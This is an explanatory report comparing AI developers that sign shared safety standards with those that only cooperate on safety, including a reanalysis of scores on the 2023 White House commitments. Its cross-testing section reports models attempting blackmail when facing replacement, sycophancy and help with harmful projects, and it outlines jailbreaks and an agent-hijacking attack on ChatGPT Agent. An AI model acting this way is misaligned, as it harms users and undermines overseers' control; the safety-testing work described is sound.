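# Do AI developers that adopt a shared safety standard differ from those that only cooperate on safety?

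## What it means to adopt a safety standard, and what it means to cooperate

A safety standard for artificial intelligence is a text that sets out what a company should do to keep its AI models from causing serious harm. It covers which dangers to test for, what protections to build, and when to hold a model back. Companies and governments have written many of these standards since 2023. The *frontier developers*, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, have signed some and rejected others. These companies also cooperate on safety without accepting a common rule, by sharing test methods and warnings or by letting a government institute try out a model before release.

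Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk-management initiatives remained voluntary, though the European Union, South Korea and California had begun to write some of the practices into law. They also reported that the extent to which developers keep their voluntary commitments is not yet well known. This makes it hard to tell whether companies that sign a shared standard differ from those that only cooperate, but much of the difficulty is that both "sign" and "differ" can mean more than one thing.

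### Adopters, partial adopters and cooperators

An *adopter* is a developer that has formally accepted a safety text that other developers have also accepted. Mistral AI is one, because it signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A *partial adopter* has accepted some parts of a shared text and declined others, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists both companies' signatures. A *cooperator* shares tests, tools, access or information on safety without accepting a common rule of conduct. For example, a developer cooperates when it tells its competitors about a new risk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A *signatory* is any company that has signed a given text, whatever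 the text requires.

These labels describe a company's relation to one text, so a company can be an adopter of one text and not of another. Meta declined the EU code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), but it is among the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord of 2026. Google signed both, then stayed out of the Paris call for AI safety and security, which OpenAI and Anthropic joined, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

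A *safety framework*, which is easy to confuse with a shared standard, is a developer's own published policy on severe risks, stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework usually works through if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, then the company will add stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring. The frameworks are similar in outline but differ in what they require. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Meta stops development if a model reaches the top of its risk scale, while Nvidia requires a detailed risk assessment and an independent committee's approval for a model at the top of its own scale.

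Publishing a framework does not make a company an adopter, since no other company has accepted that text. The commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 complicate this slightly, because they are a shared text in which each signatory mainly promised to write its own framework.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

The names of these arrangements (code, call, accord, commitments) give little away. Six questions do better:

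1. Is there a common text?
2. Who accepted it?
3. Can a breach be recognised?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?
6. What does leaving cost?

Without a common text, there is no shared standard for judging developers. Meta and Nvidia can each fully comply with their own policies and still handle equally dangerous models quite differently.

A safety standard binds only the companies that accept it, so it matters which ones have signed. Researchers also need to know when each company signed to tell whether signing changed its behaviour, because lists of signatories grow. The British government's page for the Seoul pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that organisations were added after the first announcement.

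The wording of a commitment also affects whether outsiders can check it. The Seoul text, held in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times. Companies will assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". A company that assesses nothing during training can reply that no assessment was appropriate, and no outsider can show otherwise. The same text also contains a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which outsiders could check by looking for the document online. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) attempts to make the vague clause specific enough for omissions to show. It lists what a developer should share, including where its computing clusters are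 and who owns them, what security measures it has taken, which internal and external teams will run the tests, and how many weeks they will have.

The White House accord has the same mixture. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a commitment they will either meet or miss. But in the White House wording reproduced in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company only "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January 2027. A company could therefore keep that commitment even if no committee meets.

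Being able to recognise a breach helps only if someone is in a position to see it. Bengio and colleagues found little public information about safety frameworks and no standardised external audits, which leaves outsiders relying heavily on the developer's own account. An *independent evaluator*, a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its controls, changes that. So does a promise made to a particular party, because that party can tell whether it has been kept. At the Bletchley summit of 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report relayed by Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

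A *sanction* is a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a lawsuit, expulsion or the loss of a certificate. Without one, a company that breaches the standard faces some embarrassment at most. A sanction does little if a company can withdraw the day before it breaks the rule, so the list also includes what a company loses by leaving.

### Voluntary or mandatory is a different distinction

Knowing whether a text is voluntary or legally binding does not answer all six questions, because a voluntary text can have sanctions behind it and a law can have almost nobody checking compliance.

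The clearest example of a voluntary text with sanctions is the Data Privacy Framework, a programme under which American companies can receive personal data from Europe if they promise to handle it by a set of principles. Once a company has publicly committed itself, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, or another agency with jurisdiction can enforce the promise under US law, as the International Trade Administration (2023) explained in a letter to the British government. The Department of Commerce keeps a public list of members and requires each to certify its compliance again every year. It removes those that fail to do so or persistently break the rules, and publishes the reason. A company that leaves must still apply the principles to the data it received as a member for as long as it keeps that data. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows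 that the programme still runs on the same terms, with companies making a public declaration and a regulator overseeing them.

The law firm Kelley Drye argued in 2023, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, that the FTC could treat AI safety pledges the same way. The FTC may act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, and it had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with the Data Privacy Framework's two predecessors. The pledges that seven AI companies had just made at the White House were also public promises. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy. Kelley Drye conceded that many of the pledges were vague and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements.

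New York City barely enforced its mandatory law on hiring software. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission and publish a yearly study of whether the tool disadvantages people by race or sex. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first of its kind in the world. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's enforcement department reviewed 32 of the published studies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also placed test calls to the city's hotline about such tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department.

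New York is not unusual. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski's book on voluntary pollution programmes, cites a count of 122,226 large regulated facilities in the United States. Between 1996 and 1998, inspectors checked fewer than 1 percent of them for air, water and hazardous waste pollution.

The EU code has features of both adoption and cooperation. Signing is optional, but a developer that refuses must still show that it complies with the underlying law by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

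### Two senses of "differ"

Suppose two companies handle European data in exactly the same way, but only one belongs to the Data Privacy Framework. If both later grow careless, the FTC can hold only the member to the Framework's principles, because only the member accepted them. Joining immediately changed what others could demand of that company, before either company's behaviour had changed.

The reverse can also happen. A company might sign a document that carries no sanctions and then behave better because its own staff now expect it to, even though nobody has gained the power to compel it.

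Reading a standard's text and the law around it is mostly enough to learn what others can demand of a signatory, but it is much harder to learn whether signing changes a company's conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies against the pledges they had made, and the high scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum. This pattern is equally consistent with joining having improved their conduct and with more careful companies having joined first.

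### Selection effects and membership effects

A *selection effect* is a difference between members and outsiders that existed before anyone joined. A *membership effect* is a change in conduct caused by joining. The two are easy to confuse, as some invented numbers show.

Imagine ten developers, each with a safety score from 0 to 100. Five careful firms, averaging 70, sign a standard, and the other five, averaging 40, do not. A year later, the signers average 72 and the others 42. Signing had no effect, since both groups rose by 2 points and the gap was already 30 points before anybody signed. A newspaper could still truthfully report that signatories score 30 points higher.

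Now suppose the signers rise from 70 to 80 while the others still rise from 40 to 42. The others' 2-point gain is the best available guess at what the signers would have gained without signing, so the estimated effect of signing is (80 − 70) − (42 − 40) = 8 points. Economists call this before-and-after comparison of two groups a difference-in-differences. Comparing only the final scores would give a gap of 38 points, which overstates the effect nearly fivefold.

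| Invented case | Signers, before and after | Others, before and after | Final gap | Calculated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing changes nothing | 70 → 72 | 40 → 42 | 30 | 0 |
| Signing improves the signers | 70 → 80 | 40 → 42 | 38 | 8 |
| Signing improves the signers and the others copy them | 70 → 80 | 40 → 50 | 30 | 0 |

The last row shows how the method can underestimate a standard's effect. If outsiders imitate the signers, the standard has improved the whole industry, but the calculation returns zero. The method can also overestimate the effect. A firm that has just hired a large safety team may sign *because* it is about to improve, and the calculation then counts the improvement from hiring as an effect of the standard. With so few developers, chance matters too. The 8-point effect in the middle row could come from one signer that rose by 42 points while the other four rose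 by 2 each, which would be weak evidence about standards in general.

Sometimes the firms most likely to join a standard are average performers. Prakash and Potoski studied ISO 14001, an environmental management certificate that nearly 50,000 facilities had adopted, and found that it appealed more to firms with middling records than to leaders or laggards. In such cases, the non-members include both very good and very bad performers, so their average may be close to the members', and a single year's scores could show no gap even if the certificate had greatly improved its members' performance. Prakash and Potoski therefore tested whether members improved more than they would have without the certificate. They found that American facilities did, on average, spending less time in breach of regulations and releasing less toxic pollution. Membership can therefore improve performance, at least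 in a programme with outside auditors and a certificate that members can lose.

### Why join, and why join and do nothing

Research on voluntary programmes discusses reputation more than any other motive for joining. *Green Clubs*, an economic model of environmental programmes, treats membership as a club good, meaning that one member's use of the programme's reputation leaves no less for the others, and outsiders get no share of it. This reputation matters to customers because a buyer who cannot inspect a supplier's safety work can still ask whether the supplier is a member.

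Lighter regulation is another incentive to join. Bertuzzi reported that signatories of the EU code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that declined would miss the legal certainty that comes with signing. But regulatory relief does not reliably attract members. Nash found that the government-run environmental programmes offering the most relief tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to the way agencies design them.

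A developer may also want its rivals to follow the same rule. Safety testing takes time and money, so a company that does it alone gives its competitors an advantage. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the three direct competitors were planning a joint standards body in September 2026. Concern about losing ground to rivals would help explain the plan, though public alarm about AI was also pushing them toward it.

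None of these motives requires a company to change anything after it has signed, and Prakash and Potoski stress that joining a programme is a separate decision from following its rules. If outsiders cannot tell which members comply, a member that does not comply saves the expense and still shares the group's good reputation. They call this shirking, and their remedies are outside audits, published findings and penalties. Some of the programmes they survey had turned out to be little more than public relations.

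A company can also join in good faith and change nothing, because the text it signs describes what it already does. Kelley Drye noted that some of the 2023 White House pledges matched practices already common among the companies that made them. A company that pledges only its existing practices shows a membership effect of zero. Its signature may still matter later if money gets tight and it wants to drop a practice, because it could no longer change the policy quietly without breaking a promise.

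## Cooperation without a common rule: the Frontier Model Forum, joint tests and government testing agreements

Frontier developers cooperate on safety in three main ways. They share warnings and methods through the Frontier Model Forum. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tested each other's models. Several also let government institutes examine models before release. None of this commits a developer to a rule about what it may build or release, but outsiders can learn things about a model from this cooperation that they couldn't learn from a signed pledge.

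### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcements at the time. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement by its executive director to a congressional subcommittee, names the same six members. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one executive from each of the six companies and operating revenue of $3 million for 2025, an average of $500,000 per member, which is very little for companies of this size.

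To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model released in December 2026 would have to beat the models in wide use by December 2025, which a company some months behind the leaders could manage. The founding announcement, in the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, set a harder test by requiring a model to exceed the most advanced models then in existence. The Forum says it chose the looser definition to bring in more companies.

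The applicant must also have a safety record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires the applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for handling them, and support outside research and testing. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

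These criteria are a common text of a sort, but they mostly govern who can join. A company would still qualify if its reviewers had the power to delay a launch but had never used it. The criteria also set no limits on what members will release, so two members can set quite different limits for themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum asks developers for a safety record before admitting them. This selection effect may account for some of the high scores its members received on the White House pledges.

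#### What the members tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement on sharing information that the six companies signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, including *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. It also covers threats to the models, such as a group trying to break in, and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at developing chemical weapons.

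Suppose Google finds a phrasing that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The same phrasing may well work on Claude and ChatGPT, so a private warning would let Anthropic and OpenAI block it before it spreads. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no counts or examples, so outsiders cannot verify the benefit from the report.

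The channel is confidential, and the Forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the companies within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Meserole told Congress that companies still need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control rules, and on when the public could obtain information they voluntarily give an agency.

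The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and says that it "enables" members to share, which suggests that they have no duty to. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that exchanges with governments may be informal and "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". A member that found an embarrassing flaw and did not share it would apparently break no rule, and because the channel is private, nobody outside it would notice.

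#### Expulsion and the cost of leaving

The Forum's published criteria include no procedure for expelling a member. The four founders and the two companies that joined later were all still members in June 2026, so none had been expelled. Any expulsion would presumably be up to the board, on which the accused company and its five competitors each hold a seat. Those competitors might well be lenient, since any of them could later face expulsion too.

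Once its three years were up, a company could leave at little financial cost, but it would stop receiving the warnings. This gives members a reason to stay that many pledges don't offer. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members, which would protect more models but give companies less reason to stay.

#### Published guidance and shared tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five technical reports and eighteen shorter briefs published by the end of July 2026. They explain how to test for dangerous capabilities, how to set thresholds, which protections to build and how to use outside assessors. A May 2025 brief on biological risk comes closest to a common rule. According to the annual report, it sets out an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards.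 The membership criteria do not prevent a developer that disagrees from using a different threshold.

Some of this advice could become a standard. Meserole pointed to a project at INCITS, an American information technology standards committee, to write a standard for managing frontier AI risks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports on a separate effort, a standards body that the three companies are planning.

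The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors also set up the AI Safety Fund, which has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help a researcher fix problems in virus experiments. Regulators, academics and safety teams at any company can use it. If non-members become safer by using the test, comparing them with members will understate the Forum's effect.

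### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and each published a report in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already available to the public. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

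Anthropic mostly put the models into invented situations and watched what they did. In one kind of test, a model working as an office assistant learns that its operators plan to replace it and finds information it could use against them. Anthropic reported that every model it studied, including its own, at least sometimes tried blackmail. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with plainly harmful projects, including terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. Overall, Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models.

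In its tests, OpenAI found that Claude generally followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions that test for hallucination, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more.

A company's own staff may lack a rival's motive to look for faults. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is also fairly believable, since it did Anthropic no commercial good. But each company knew that the other was writing a report about it, which may have encouraged both to be polite. The two reports can't be combined into a ranking, because the companies used different tests and each knew its own models better.

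Each side kept control of nearly everything else. It could withhold its unreleased models and the details of how it had trained its released ones, and it chose which of its own tests to run. The exercise covered only released models, so no result could have delayed a launch. The findings about GPT-4o also did not oblige OpenAI to withdraw it, and the company kept offering it to paying customers for months.

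Access for safety tests also depended on the model owner's continued consent. In early August 2025, before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude for an alleged breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and it did not oblige either to hold another. One of its weaknesses was the lack of a shared measure, which the Forum has since begun to address. In November 2026, the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

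Assessors using this scale give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four measures: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that makes a model help knock a website offline might score zero on the first measure, because criminals already sell that service.

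The scale is still preliminary, and the Forum has not yet established whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Even a perfect scale would only measure how serious a jailbreak is, so two members could agree that one is critical, and one member could fix it overnight while the other took a month.

### Testing agreements with governments

The American testing body is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident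 Response Practices*.

Five developers had announced agreements with the centre by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first, in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These five overlap only partly with the Forum's members.

| Developer | Joined the Forum | US testing agreement |
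|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 (founder) | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| OpenAI | July 2023 (founder) | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google | July 2023 (founder) | May 2026, through Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | July 2023 (founder) | May 2026 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Not among the five |
| Meta | May 2024 | Not among the five |
| xAI | Not a member | May 2026 |

The agreements of May 2026 let the centre test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Access to these versions matters because a tester who asks an ordinary model for help with a weapon and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguard but little about what the model could do if somebody got past it.

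In Britain, the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Google DeepMind announced a closer research partnership with the AI Security Institute that December. The memoranda state intentions and are not legally binding. The institute has nonetheless made progress since April 2024, when it was still waiting for most of the access that developers had promised at Bletchley. By its 2025 review, it had tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. It has continued to publish results, including an April 2026 evaluation of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks.

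#### Can a bad result stop a release?

Neither institute can forbid a developer from releasing a model, because NIST is not a regulator and the British institute has no statutory power over developers. They can tell a company what they found and recommend a fix, but the company decides whether to make it. A government that learned of a serious danger could try other means, such as public criticism or refusing to buy the product, but these are not part of the testing agreements.

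Because the arrangements are voluntary, a developer that stopped providing its models would presumably break no law, but it would lose free expert testing and might annoy a government whose goodwill it wants. The government can change its part of the arrangements too. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

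Outsiders would struggle to spot a breach by either side. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It then kept the framework from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company could ignore a requirement in the framework without any journalist or customer knowing the requirement existed.

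The American centre has also become a weaker check. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

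The end of publication is probably the greater loss for accountability. A tester that cannot block a release has few ways to put pressure on a developer, and the prospect of a published bad result is one of them. If the results stay private, the developer can ignore them with little harm to its reputation.

### Access compared with a signed pledge

In September 2025 OpenAI described the American centre's test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws that looked harmless at first because of the product's other defences. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

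OpenAI gave the British institute deeper access to test its protections against biological misuse. The testers could use versions of the models trained to comply with harmful requests, and could read the reasoning of the internal system that monitors conversations for danger. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and some of these reports led to engineering changes.

Outside testing can uncover dangers that signing a pledge would not. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and relies on its own tests to keep that promise. A second developer makes no promise but lets government experts test its model. If both models are dangerous and the first developer's tests are poor, it will release its model in good faith without anyone knowing about the danger. The second developer will at least learn from the experts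 that its model is dangerous.

The second company can still release the model, and the experts could object but couldn't point to a broken promise. The first company's critics could have held it to its promise if its tests had worked. Cooperation is therefore weaker than a shared standard when a developer knows about a danger and would prefer to ignore it. When the developer doesn't know, giving outsiders access is more useful than a promise nobody can check. Promises and outside access also work well together, because a rule against releasing dangerous models does little unless someone competent can find out which models are dangerous.

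Cooperation also makes it somewhat easier to see whether conduct has changed, since researchers can sometimes trace a repair to a particular test. In the ChatGPT Agent case, the testers reported specific flaws, which OpenAI repaired the next working day. OpenAI might eventually have found them itself, but the tests clearly led it to repair them sooner.

However, one success does not show how often such warnings lead to repairs. The public knows about this repair because OpenAI chose to write about it, and a company that did nothing about a warning would have little reason to say so publicly.

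## The 2023 White House commitments: how sixteen signatories scored

In July 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments, the first major safety text that the leading AI companies signed together. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The government set up no system to check whether the companies kept the commitments. Four researchers later searched the companies' own publications for evidence and scored all sixteen.

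### Eight commitments, three waves of signing

The signatories promised to:

1. have both staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called *red-teaming*;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and join a forum for doing so;
3. protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and leaks;
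4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, along with the results of safety tests;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach students and workers about it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

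The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the text did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so the commitments could also cover new models from companies behind the leaders.

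Officials presented the commitments as temporary. The fact sheet for the second wave, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them "an important bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

On the day of the first announcement, AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The text also set no penalties for breaking the commitments or withdrawing from them. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they were doing.

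That left journalists and campaigners to check progress, mostly by asking the companies. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, released emails from one such request. In December 2024, seventeen months after Amazon signed, the institute asked the company's press office for a statement on its progress. The commitments did not require Amazon to answer.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

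In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. They split the seventh commitment, for example, into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

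A company got one point if its own publications showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and counted only what they could find up to 31 December 2024. They scored each company on its flagship model or system of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it didn't show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. A company might also have good security but choose not to describe it, to avoid helping thieves. The scores could also be too generous, since the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for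 example, got its point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platform makes child abuse harder to detect.

Two of the researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this rate "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Companies received a point in about 53 percent of cases, and two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording.

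With about seven disputed judgements per company, a difference of one or two points between companies means very little, but a ten-point difference is much harder to attribute to the scorers.

### The scores

The totals below come from the score sheet in the full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Company | Signed | Forum member at end of 2024 | Points out of 30 | Score |
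|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
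| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% |

The average score is 53.3 percent. It depends partly on how the researchers divided the text into indicators, because public reporting has seven and security only three. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49 percent.

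All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote those models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

#### Where the published figures disagree

The study gives two different averages for model-weight security, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its table of results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets all three security points by default because the researchers didn't think it trained frontier models. Those points raise the average across the sixteen companies from 16.7 to 22.9 percent. Without them, eleven companies score zero, as the abstract states. The conference version of October 2025 still gives 17 percent and lists Palantir among the eleven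 companies with zero. The lower figure is more informative because it doesn't credit a company for guarding weights it doesn't have. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives an average of 18 percent.

Adobe's score of 36.7 percent matches its individual points, which add up to 11, though it too looks wrong in the running text, where it is listed between Nvidia at 50 percent and Cohere at 43. The list omits Salesforce, which scored 50 percent on the sheet, so Adobe most likely appears in Salesforce's place. The averages used here include Adobe's score unchanged.

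The running text has other errors, though none changes the overall picture. It gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same score as OpenAI, 83.3 percent, and gives Google 80 percent. Those scores would give the Forum's members an average of 77.2 percent, but the text reports 74.4 percent, which matches the score sheet. The text's averages for the other groups are about two points lower than the sheet's, again mostly because of Palantir.

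### Forum members and early signatories

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent.

These comparisons are nearly the same because the first wave consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, below the second wave's average, so the first wave's advantage comes entirely from the Forum members. One company is too few to prove that early signing made no difference, but the scores give no separate evidence that it did.

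#### Do the members score well because they are members?

The researchers gave each Forum member two points, citing the Forum as the reason. One was for sharing information with other companies, and the other was for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. A third indicator, for belonging to any suitable forum, doesn't affect the comparison between members and non-members, because all sixteen companies met it through a government-run consortium.

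Removing the two indicators lowers the six members' combined score by 12 points and the other ten companies' by 4. The members then have 122 of a possible 168 points (72.6 percent), and the others have 118 of 280 (42.1 percent). The gap shrinks from 33.8 to 30.5 percentage points, so about nine-tenths of it remains. Removing all four information-sharing indicators leaves a gap of 31.5 percentage points.

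The members were also ahead on all eight commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Forum members | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 83% | 35% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 44% | 10% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 75% | 43% |
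| Society's challenges and education | 3 | 50% | 27% |

The other signatories' 10 percent score for security comes entirely from default credit given to Palantir. Default credit also contributed to the high scores for marking content. Eight companies, seven of them outside the Forum, got all four points because their flagship models produced no sound or images. Excluding the commitment on marking content would widen the gap between Forum members and the other signatories to 37 percentage points.

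The members published more evidence of safety work, and the rubric's credit for membership explains little of their lead. The Forum's entry requirements may explain more of it. The four founders averaged 78.3 percent, against 66.7 percent for the later members, Amazon and Meta. The founders may have scored higher because they had been members longer, or because the companies that cared most about safety were the ones that founded the Forum.

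Size and resources probably explain some of the rest. Testing a model for biological risks and writing up the results takes specialists, and the Forum's members could afford them. But money alone isn't enough, since Apple came last and Anthropic, which is far smaller, came second. Apple also had less time after signing, five months compared with at least fifteen for every other company.

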